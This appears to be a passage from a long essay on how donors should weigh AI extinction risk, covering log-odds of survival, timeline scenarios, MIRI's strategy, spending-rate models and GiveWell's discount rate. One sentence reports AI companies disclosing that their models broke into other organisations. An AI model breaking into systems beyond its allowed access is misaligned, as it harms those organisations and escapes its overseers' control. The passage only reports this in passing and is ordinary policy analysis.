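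Effort may achieve less in a nearly hopeless world because survival may depend on several things going right. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding a reliable alignment method and companies have a 50% chance of using it if it is found, so the chance of survival is 5%. A campaign that raises the chance of companies using it to 60% adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding the method, the same campaign would add nine points. But if only one obstacle remained, a project that dealt with it directly could achieve far more than the log-odds rule implies. Nobody has measured which description fits the danger from AI.

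The weakening also has limits. To match bed nets on present lives alone, the donor's $10 million had to cut the risk by one in four million. That means raising the odds of survival by one part in a million if the chance of survival is 50%, and by about five parts in a million if it is 5%. A pessimist therefore needs a better project than a moderate does, but perhaps not an impossibly good one.

Two donors who both give extinction by AI a 10% chance this decade may still value safety work differently. The first might think superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving and a 12.5% chance of killing everyone if it does, while the second puts these figures at 20% and 50%. Raising the odds that superintelligence goes safely by the same small percentage is then worth 1.75 times as much to the first donor, who thinks superintelligence is much more likely to arrive.

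### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson in "Death with Dignity", an essay posted on 1 April 2022. The title was partly a joke, but the reasoning was serious. He thought survival was practically out of reach and proposed that people try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both changes double the odds. The second change adds far more to the probability of survival.

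The scale was partly meant to keep people working when their efforts could barely change the probability. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, accepts the aim of maximising log-odds but argues that the talk of dignity is depressing and demotivating. (In card games, an "out" is a card that would win the hand for a player who is behind.) *Success without dignity* instead disputes the forecast, arguing that many outcomes are still possible, that luck might be enough to avoid an AI takeover, and that humanity is in the middle of the curve, where extra effort does the most good.

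Log-odds are a reasonable way to track progress when the forecast is settled, since they rise whenever the probability rises. But they mislead a donor choosing between gambles. Suppose one plan leaves humanity a 2% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 10% chance. A donor who wants humanity to survive should choose the second plan because its overall chance is higher, at 5.05%, even though its average log-odds correspond to only about 1%.

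Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a scheme will work on the grounds that everyone will die if it doesn't. He objected that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five independent ones, each with a 30% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.24%. He added that surprises usually make hard projects harder, and that desperate schemes are often harmful and take resources from more realistic work. If a world did survive, he expected it to contain people who had kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready when an unexpected opportunity came.

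Surviving worlds are also hard to plan for because they may be strange. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* gives the examples of an AI-enabled coup, terrorist attacks that stop AI development and a collapse of civilisation. A grant that moves power from AI companies to governments might do good if humanity survived because governments acted unusually wisely, but harm if AI development stopped only because governments had blundered into a nuclear war. Whatever event saved humanity might also wipe out the grant's effects.

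A donor can still give more weight to worlds where effort can help. Suppose a donor thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 60%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. By the *p*(1 − *p*) rule, about 96% of the value of a small push comes from the 60% case. The donor should plan mainly for that case, while remembering that it has only a 50% chance of being true. Yudkowsky's warning applies to people who forget the 50%, or who keep adding assumptions without multiplying their probabilities.

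### Early, middle and late dates

Donors must also decide which date to plan for. Some people favour the earliest plausible date for powerful AI, on the grounds that the danger would be greater and fewer people would be ready. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, argues that this leaves out too much. Its subject is leverage, or how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one. How likely each scenario is remains a separate question. The note compares three dates by which AI systems might fully automate AI research and development:

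- **End of 2027.** A leading American company probably gets there first, and capabilities then rise very quickly. Governments have done little to prepare. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but little time to spend it well.
- **End of 2035.** America probably still leads, though China might. Institutions have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
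- **End of 2045.** America and China are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had 20 more years to learn and raise money, and might be able to employ large numbers of AI systems with human-level ability.

As with extinction, preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves would be better. The note's two authors, Mia and Will, estimated the value of that future separately for each date by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that no takeover happens and that the earlier conditions in the table hold:

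| | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain successfully | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
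| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will both put 2035 highest. In the 2027 scenario, sudden progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045, an authoritarian government is more likely to be in the lead. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, but this does not change the order. Mia and Will left out the chance of reaching a near-best future once all four conditions hold, which they assumed was the same for every date, so the ratios between dates are more meaningful than the values themselves.

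Mia's estimate is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and Will's is 54% higher. Suppose the two dates are equally likely and someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. They should plan for 2027 only if they could cut the risk in the 2027 scenario by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 on Will's.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well pass this test, because skilled people would be scarcer than money if AI arrived early. It advises them to focus on short timelines. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, since spending tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027 would be hard. More time would let them build organisations, train researchers and perhaps later pay for AI labour. However, a grant that lets an experienced researcher stop fundraising and get back to work could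 help within weeks.

For work meant to improve the future if no takeover happens, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045. A takeover seems less likely on longer timelines, so such work is more likely to matter.

Mia and Will have little confidence in their numbers. They describe several as guesses, and at first they thought the future would probably be more valuable on longer timelines. They also say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They care more about the method, which includes estimating the value of what a prevention grant would save. The case for their advice to funders has since become stronger, because a grant made in late 2026 has little more than a year to work before the end of 2027.

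### How to split a budget

A donor who is unsure of the date can divide the money between scenarios, and the right division depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the money spent on a scenario does the same amount of good there. If scenario *i* has probability *P*ᵢ and leverage *L*ᵢ, and the donor spends *x*ᵢ on it, the expected good is the sum of *P*ᵢ*L*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ. The next dollar spent on scenario *i* adds *P*ᵢ*L*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. In the best plan this amount is the same for every scenario, since otherwise the donor could do more expected good by moving money from one to another. Each scenario's share is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage.

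Suppose AI research becomes fully automated early with 30% probability and later with 70% probability, and that effort has 1.5 times as much leverage in the early scenario. Multiplying probability by relative leverage gives 0.45 for the early scenario and 0.70 for the later one. If the budget is split in proportion to these products, the early scenario gets 0.45/1.15, or about 39%. The donor with $10 million would spend about $3.9 million on it. The extra leverage raises the early scenario's share by nine percentage points, but most of the budget still goes to the later one.

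If returns didn't diminish, the whole budget would go to the later scenario, because 0.70 is more than 0.45. If the good done grew with the square root of spending, the early scenario's share would be about 29%. A donor who doesn't know how fast returns diminish should treat 39% as a rough guide.

Under this rule, disagreements about the future's value affect the split between scenarios only if they change the ratios between the values for different dates. For example, a donor might give the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios probabilities of 20%, 45% and 35%, and expect to cut takeover risk by the same amount in each. The shares are then about 20%, 57% and 23% with Mia's values for the future, and 16%, 56% and 28% with Will's. The split hardly changes, even though Mia's values are three to five times as high as Will's.

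Under logarithmic returns, every scenario with any probability and leverage gets some money, since the first dollar spent on it seems enormously valuable. But in practice a research group needs a minimum budget. Other donors have also usually spent something already, so the shares should describe everyone's combined spending. Suppose others have spent $90 million, including $54 million on the early scenario, and a donor has $10 million to add. The ideal early share of the $100 million total would be $39 million, so the donor should put all $10 million into the later scenario.

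### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had to make a choice of this kind when it lost faith in its own research. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the creation of AI smarter than humans, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a new research push in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares judged that this had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

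MIRI (2024) said it turned to policy mainly because alignment research, its own and other people's, had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster. Governments and the public, meanwhile, had responded better than MIRI expected. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described a US Senate forum where each guest was first asked for their probability of doom. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. A pessimist is right to compare plans this way, because a plan that will probably fail can still be the best one available.

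A colleague disagreed in a note in the same update, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than public campaigning over the next few years. One reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical work. MIRI kept a small research programme, which limited its losses if the critics were right.

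The new strategy brought MIRI much more attention. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with them drew millions of views. MIRI drafted an international agreement, and some members of the US Congress told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its end-of-year appeal raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, but Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves have roughly tripled.

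These results show that people will listen to MIRI and pay for its work, but not that extinction has become less likely. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Events may also have done more than the campaign to raise public concern. A Bloomberg article from September 2026, available in a Greek version on Insider.gr, says that people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Their fears reached a wide public only after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Bourgon had anticipated something similar, arguing that early policy work could prove useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed politicians.

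In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one donor asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects with their costs and results. An employee replied that MIRI mainly seeks donors willing to fund long shots. Speaking personally, the employee called the book a clear success and said that an ambitious research project in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Both judgments may be correct, but they do little to help a donor predict whether the next project will work. It would be more useful to know which officials have used the draft agreement and what they did differently as a result.

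## How fast to spend, and whether to favour quick benefits

MIRI must now decide how fast to spend reserves that have roughly tripled, and the donor with $10 million faces the same decision. Money held back can earn interest and pay for better-informed grants later, but it will do no good if humanity dies out first.

### The hazard rate as a discount rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. People who value future welfare as much as present welfare may still need one, because a future benefit arrives only if someone is there to receive it. If the annual risk of extinction (the hazard rate) is a constant *h*, a benefit due in year *t* is worth (1 − *h*)ᵗ of the same benefit now, which is the same as discounting at a rate of *h*.

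The rule for splitting a budget between scenarios also works for splitting it between years. Suppose the good done each year grows with the logarithm of that year's spending. Each year should then get a share of the fund proportional to the chance that humanity survives to see it. If the annual hazard is *h*, those chances are 1, 1 − *h*, (1 − *h*)² and so on. They add up to 1/*h*, so this year's share is *h*. The same reasoning applies next year to whatever is left. Interest doesn't affect the split, because under logarithmic returns, spending 5% more adds the same amount of good whether the original sum is large or small. The donor should spend $100,000 this year if the hazard is 1% and $1 million if it is 10%. If investments earn 5% a year, the fund will grow in the first case and shrink in the second.

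The economist Frank Ramsey worked out the general rule in 1928, and *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies it to giving. If *r* is the interest rate, δ the total discount rate and η a measure of how fast returns diminish, the best share to spend each year is (*r*η − *r* + δ)/η. If returns are logarithmic, η = 1 and the share equals δ. If returns diminish faster (η = 2) and interest is 5%, the best shares at discount rates of 1% and 10% are 3% and 7.5%, so the forecast of extinction matters less than it does with logarithmic returns. If they diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), the best share at a 10% discount rate is 15%. At a 1% discount rate there is no best plan, because waiting longer to spend the money would always do more good.

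Saved money can lose its use in ways other than extinction. A government might seize it, its managers might come to want something else, or the best opportunities might disappear. Each of these risks adds to the discount rate. After what he called a cursory look at institutions designed to last, Trammell guessed that about 0.5% a year lose their money or their purpose. Surveys of people in effective altruism suggest a much higher rate for individuals, with something like 10% a year drifting away from their earlier commitments. For donors who doubt their own resolve, this risk is a stronger reason to give quickly, or to hand the money to a lasting institution, than most forecasts of extinction.

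AI can raise the discount rate even if nobody dies. A very good outcome might leave so little need for charity that donors would have nothing important left to spend their savings on. If the median date for such a change is ten years away and the chance is the same each year, that chance is about 6.7% a year.

A temporary danger justifies slower spending than a permanent one. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year for ten years and 0.1% a year after that. The chances of surviving to each future year now add up to about 355, so the best share to spend this year is below 0.3%. The share is this low because humanity has a 35% chance of surviving the ten years, after which the money could do good for centuries. Discounting by another 2% a year for other losses lowers the total to about 20 and raises the share to about 5%. A donor therefore needs to estimate how many years the money is likely to stay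 useful, which depends on later hazards and other losses as well as this year's hazard.

### Patient giving

Trammell is the best-known advocate of waiting. In an interview titled *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues for investing now and leaving the spending to people who will have more money and know more about how to use it. He accepts that a fund set up to do this might fail or lose its purpose, but thinks the potential benefits outweigh those risks.

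His more original argument concerns other funders, most of whom have some pure time preference, meaning they prefer benefits sooner simply because they are sooner. From a patient donor's point of view, these funders spend too much now and leave too little for later, and the donor can correct this only by saving. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell argues that a patient donor must therefore consider how their own spending schedule affects everyone else's. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he finds that patient funders invest all their money for long periods in various circumstances.

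For example, suppose other donors hold $90 million for a cause, earn 5% a year on it and spend only that return, $4.5 million a year. A donor with $10 million and a discount rate of 1% would like the cause to receive 1% of the combined $100 million this year, or $1 million. It already receives $4.5 million, so the donor should give nothing for now. If the others never change their plans, the donor should start paying out only when the $10 million has grown to $360 million, which takes more than 70 years. With a discount rate of 10%, the same donor should start giving about $2.7 million a year immediately and would run out of money within ten years.

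The case for patience therefore depends heavily on a low hazard. At 5% interest, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years. After allowing for the chance that nobody is left to spend it, its expected value is $1.47 at a hazard of 1% a year but only $0.57 at 10%. Better knowledge might make up some of the difference, but at the 10% hazard later grants would have to be about 1.8 times as effective to match spending the dollar now.

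In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) found that simple models don't strongly favour giving now or giving later. Giving later looks better if nobody else is funding the work, while giving now looks better if the movement or outside spending will grow quickly, presumably because later years will have plenty of money anyway. By contrast, Trammell's impatient funders spend early and leave later years short of money, so a donor has to judge when other funders will spend.

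How fast to spend can also depend on the size of the fund. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, a summary of a master's thesis, considers one philanthropist who wants humanity to last as long as possible. With a small fund, the best plan is to spend nothing on reducing risk until the money has grown past a threshold. This may not apply to a small donor in a field with large ones, because the donors' combined money may already be past the threshold.

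### Enough safety research by an unknown date

The logarithmic rule assumes that each year's spending does good in that year. Safety research, however, has to reach some unknown amount before advanced AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. The research can help if it is finished in any earlier year, but may be useless if it is still incomplete by then.

Michael Dickens built a simple model of this problem in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, all donors act together, with a fixed fund. Once a decade, over two centuries, they choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. If they have done enough research when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, humanity survives and they can spend any remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research needed and the time until AGI arrives are both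 uncertain, and either could be far above its median.

If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is ten years away, the donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If it is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

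Dickens calls this a toy model, and its low spending rates depend heavily on one assumption. The donors value leftover money by its logarithm, so they are very reluctant to run down the fund. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value and the only goal was to minimise the chance of extinction. The best plan was then to spend a much larger percentage of the fund each decade and, under some conditions, all of it at once. A donor who expects money to be nearly useless after AGI should trust the earlier version more.

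Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached higher figures. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases as much as 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

Their model has a single funder with about $4 billion, who divides spending between safety research and influence over how AI develops. Research and influence both accumulate, but they can also lose value, for instance if a company the funder has influenced falls behind its rivals. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, on which early efforts achieve little, middling ones a lot and late ones little again. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for everything else, the average share to spend each year from 2022 to 2030 was roughly:

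| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The ranges are there because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same cases in different passages.)

A funder should spend faster on a harder problem if AGI is near, but slower if AGI is further away. With little time left, a funder facing a hard problem must spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve, where extra money helps most. With more time, it is better to let the money grow and spend more later. A funder with a tenth of the money should also save more, because it can't yet afford to reach the steep part.

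The best spending schedule is sometimes only slightly better than spending a steady 4% a year, split equally between research and influence. It raises the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

Much of the gap between the two models probably arises because Cook and Corlouer give no weight to the value of money after AGI. They also assume that spending has diminishing returns within each year, so a funder cannot leave everything to the last moment, whereas Dickens assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence gets more expensive as competitors arrive, which is a reason to buy it early. They expected capital to grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over ten years. With growth of only 5%, the best spending rate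 is lower, though still above what funders were spending. Their growth forecast soon looked too hopeful, when FTX, whose foundation they had named as an important funder, went bankrupt the following month.

A funder might instead hope to keep money for a final effort once AGI is clearly close. Cook and Corlouer tested this by adding a warning period. Six months of warning improved the results by 36% and a year improved them by 56%, but to their surprise, the warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. They found that saving for a late AGI date while expecting an early one is only occasionally the best plan, because it requires, among other things, a low chance of success now, a large achievable improvement in later decades and a low discount rate.

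Neither model deals well with a shortage of people. One commenter on Dickens's essay thought the largest funder set its pace by whether it could find good projects, rather than by AI timelines. Dickens then tried a version with labour in place of money. He assumed the field had 1% of the workers it needed and could increase its capacity by 20% a year through recruitment and training. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until then. That would be a terrible plan if AGI arrived in 2035, which shows how much the answer can depend on the assumed growth rate.

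Both models support faster spending when AGI seems near, but someone whose median AGI date is within ten years could still defend any rate from 5% to 35%. Cook and Corlouer's column for a 2030 median assumed AGI was about eight years away, so in late 2026 it corresponds roughly to a median of 2034, although the stock of research and the available money have changed since.

### What large funders are doing

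Some of the largest funders have sped up their spending since then, partly because of AI. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) mainly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, an increase of over 50%. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures.

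Coefficient Giving has increased its health giving even more. In December 2025 it allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025), and in July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion. It then made its largest grant ever, $276 million together with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announces faster giving across the whole health and wellbeing portfolio in 2026 and 2027. The money for GiveWell may not continue at this level, since Coefficient described it as "a one-off surge, not a new steady state" (quoted in *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*).

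GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, plans to give $1 billion a year as part of a $25 billion pledge, according to Granted AI (2026), a commercial site about grants. That would be 4% of the pledge each year.

None of these totals shows the share of capital that funders now spend on AI safety, so they are not directly comparable with Cook and Corlouer's 5%. They do, however, show that large donors can change their pace of spending quickly.

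Faster spending usually means funding weaker projects. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expects to add about $90 million in grants. Its weakest grants will now do about a quarter less good per dollar. At a hazard of 10% and interest of 5%, waiting a year reduces the expected good a donation does by only about 5%, so a donor who is sure to find an unfunded project at the old threshold next year should wait for it. But GiveWell lowered the threshold because it expects more money to arrive, and if it does, next year's donors would probably fund such a project anyway.

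Coefficient Giving is speeding up its spending partly because of AI. It argues that if advanced AI arrives safely, it could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health and development aid, so a fixed budget for those causes should be spent sooner. This argument depends on the new wealth reaching the people whom aid now helps, not on extinction. Two other reasons for the change are that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster and that Coefficient now expects more money from other donors in future.

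Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that AI looks most useful against burdens such as tropical disease, heat and unreliable weather forecasts. But poor government may hold countries back more than these burdens do, and AI could make it worse by giving rulers cheaper surveillance and less need for their people's labour. Automation in rich countries could also remove the advantage of cheap labour, which has helped poor countries grow through manufacturing. New medicines would also need clinics, trained staff and supply chains to reach patients. If this is right, ordinary health programmes may remain valuable long after very capable AI arrives.

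Smaller donors have argued about the same question. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who had pledged part of their income to charity, reasoned that after superintelligence they would either be dead or have little left to contribute, so they should give to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might displace most human labour, leaving billions poor while the returns to capital rose, so a donor who had saved would have more to give when need was great. He added that an outcome good for humans might not be good for animals. Tristan Cook, who co-wrote the 2022 model, thought it more likely that capital would be useless, because he expected human disempowerment or extinction.

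Maresca's case depends on both high returns and a fair chance that money will still be useful. If that chance is 50%, a dollar that earns 5% a year for ten years is worth about $0.81 in expectation, so the donor should give now unless later needs are at least 1.2 times as pressing. If AI raised returns to 15% a year, the same dollar would be worth about $2. Cook could then be right to give now only if he puts the chance that money will still be useful below about 25%, or expects to find worse uses for it later.

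### Quick and slow benefits

Donors who help people and animals alive now must also choose between programmes whose benefits arrive at different speeds. Treating the hazard as continuous, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*). A steady benefit that lasts from year *a* to year *b* keeps a fraction (e^(−*ha*) − e^(−*hb*))/(*h*(*b* − *a*)) of the value it would have without the hazard:

| Benefit | Hazard 1% a year | 3% | 10% |
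|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief felt over the next year | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |
| Sixty more years of life | 75% | 46% | 17% |
| Higher income in years 8 to 48 | 76% | 46% | 11% |
| An animal welfare law in force in years 5 to 25 | 86% | 65% | 26% |

An example for the income row might be a child whose treatment leads to better-paid work as an adult. The law loses value because human extinction would end farming, leaving no farm animals for it to protect.

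An extinction risk of 1% a year is close to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. At that rate, slow benefits lose at most about a quarter of their value. A risk of 10% a year means a 65% chance of extinction within ten years, far above most forecasts in the previous section. So even a donor who accepts a frightening forecast may have little reason to change which programmes they support.

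Whether a slow programme is still better than a quick one depends on how much better it would be without the hazard. A hazard of 1% a year divides the advantage of saving a life over quick pain relief by 1.3, and a hazard of 10% divides it by 5.7. If a life-saving programme would do ten times as much good as pain relief without the hazard, it remains the better choice at both rates. If it would do three times as much, it is better at 1% and worse at 10%.

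A donor who is unsure of the annual hazard should work out the value of a benefit under each possible hazard and then average those values, rather than average the hazards first. Suppose 1% and 10% are equally likely. Sixty years of life keep 75% of their value at 1% and 17% at 10%, for an average of about 46%. Using the average hazard of 5.5% gives only 29%, which is too low because most of the value comes from the possibility that the hazard is small. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* similarly criticizes GiveWell's use of a single rate.

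In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Cook models how much donors to global health and animal welfare should spend each year on "fast" and "slow" programmes. Fast programmes, such as supplying pain medicine or paying people to eat fewer animal products, help only while they run. Slow programmes, such as education or animal welfare laws, help at first and for years afterwards. The model's inputs are the donor's AGI timelines, the return on savings, other discounting and how quickly slow benefits fade. It assumes that slow programmes do nothing further once AGI arrives, perhaps because everyone is dead or nobody is poor.

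In Cook's main example, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. In the same example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Moving those dates to 2030 and 2040 raises the best level of spending on fast programmes.

If the slow programme does 1 unit of good in its first year and its benefits fade by 5% a year, it does about 20 units in total, against 5 for the fast one. With Cook's 3% of other discounting, the two are equal when the yearly chance of AGI is about 12%, so the ranking reverses completely only above that level. Below it, the first dollar should still go to the slow programme, and fast programmes get some money only because the best slow opportunities fill up.

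Cook also suggests that funders prepare for a warning that AGI is about a year away. If it came, they would stop funding slow programmes and spend everything on fast ones, which would require organisations able to use that much money at short notice. Jackson Wagner objected that a funder convinced of imminent change should try to influence it, and that a rush into quick welfare improvements "almost seems like parody". Cook later agreed in the 2025 discussion that dumping money at the last minute was a bit silly, but still thought a higher rate of spending was reasonable. Cook also cautions that the model is sensitive to its inputs and is only an illustration.

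### GiveWell and AI timelines

GiveWell, whose recommendations guide a large amount of money, set its discount rate at 4% a year in an internal note (GiveWell, 2020). Of this, 1.7% reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and gain less from extra income. Another 0.9% covers benefits such as lower stress, which compound over time. The remaining 1.4% is for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change stops the expected benefits from arriving. GiveWell applies the rate to gains in income but not to the benefit of preventing a death.

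*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an essay from 2022, argues that 1.4% is too low. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that radically changes the world.) The researcher Ajeya Cotra had given a 50% chance of such AI by 2040, which implies a chance of about 3.8% a year. In a survey of 738 experts, the median forecast was 2059, which implies about 1.9% a year. Raising GiveWell's total rate from 4% to 5% would cut the estimated value of deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by about 45%. Deworming is especially sensitive to the rate because most of its expected benefit is higher income when the treated children grow up.

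Michael St. Jules replied that only extinction or a global catastrophe, not the arrival of transformative AI itself, would cancel the benefit of saving a life. A child who survived malaria would still be alive if AI later made the world rich, and might live longer and better than expected. He agreed that extra income would probably be worth less to people whom AI had made richer, but thought that the poorest countries might wait years for any effect. The essay's author accepted that the argument would be weaker if AI's benefits spread slowly.

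Suppose a donor expects a 5% chance each year of transformative AI, including a 1% chance of extinction. If a bed net saves someone who would otherwise live sixty more years, those years keep 75% of their expected value, because only extinction reduces it. Deworming's income gains, which come in years 8 to 48, keep 76% if AI does nothing for the poor, but only 29% if it ends poverty as soon as it arrives. The donor's view of what AI will do for poor countries therefore greatly affects the value of deworming but has little effect on that of bed nets.

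GiveWell in effect ignores extinction when it values a saved life, and St. Jules's argument does not justify doing so. GiveWell allows for catastrophe when it values income, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also cut short the saved lives. Someone who accepts a 1% hazard should reduce GiveWell's estimates for preventing young children's deaths by about a quarter. This would change few choices between life-saving charities, since their estimates would all fall by a similar proportion.

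Reviewers have generally proposed small changes. Sanjay Joshi of the charity analysts SoGive tentatively suggested a rate of 4.8%, mostly to allow for catastrophic risks. This would lower the estimated value of deworming by about 15%. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators of a review commissioned by GiveWell supported its refusal to discount future welfare merely because it is in the future, but disagreed about how to discount health benefits.

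In July 2026, GiveWell attributed its rapid growth to a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and its lower threshold. It did not list AI timelines as a reason, but its largest funder does cite AI, so short timelines are already affecting how fast money reaches GiveWell's programmes.

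## What follows if life survives but most value is lost

A donor who expects humanity to survive this century has little reason to spend quickly for fear of extinction, but may still expect the future to be worth only a small part of what it could be. In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell compare the sizes of that loss and the loss from existential catastrophe. Their model combines Surviving (S), the probability of no existential catastrophe this century, with Flourishing (F), the expected share of the best feasible value if none happens.

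### How the model works

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The expected value of everything after 2100 is then the sum of two terms:

P(survival this century) × V(future, given survival) + P(catastrophe this century) × V(future, given catastrophe)

By their strict definition of catastrophe, the second term is close to zero. The first depends on whether humanity also survives later, for something like the next billion years. On the longtermist view, a civilisation that got through this century but died out in a later one would add little. That leaves:

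P(survival this century) × P(survival later) × V(future, given both)

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes the middle probability. That probability therefore scales the value of every action equally and cannot change how the actions rank, so they drop it and are left with S × F.

High risk in later centuries, which worries Thorstad, would make work on S and work on F less valuable in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It would make both less valuable relative to bed nets. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that F is positive, which people who give great weight to suffering often deny.

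### The size of the two problems

At S = 80% and F = 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the value of the future. Raising F by one point adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, eight times as much. In general, a point of F is worth S/F points of S.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal fractions of each problem. Removing the whole risk of catastrophe would gain (1 − S) × F, or 0.02. Removing the whole shortfall in F would gain S × (1 − F), or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

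The ratio can also be written in terms of odds:

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F) = [S/(1 − S)] / [F/(1 − F)]

This is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. (F is an average value and not a probability, but the arithmetic is the same.) In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 for S and 1 to 9 for F, and 4 divided by 1/9 is 36. When S and F are equal the ratio is 1, so the larger problem is always the one with the lower figure. For other values, the problem of lost value is this many times the size of the problem of not surviving:

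| | F = 1% | F = 10% | F = 50% | F = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 5% | 5.2 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| S = 20% | 25 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| S = 50% | 99 | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| S = 80% | 396 | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| S = 95% | 1,881 | 171 | 19 | 4.8 |

The two beliefs can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. If F is 10%, survival is the larger problem only when S is below 10%. Someone who puts S at 5% should think survival is about twice as large a problem as lost value. At S = 30%, catastrophe is more likely than not, but lost value is nearly four times as large a problem as survival.

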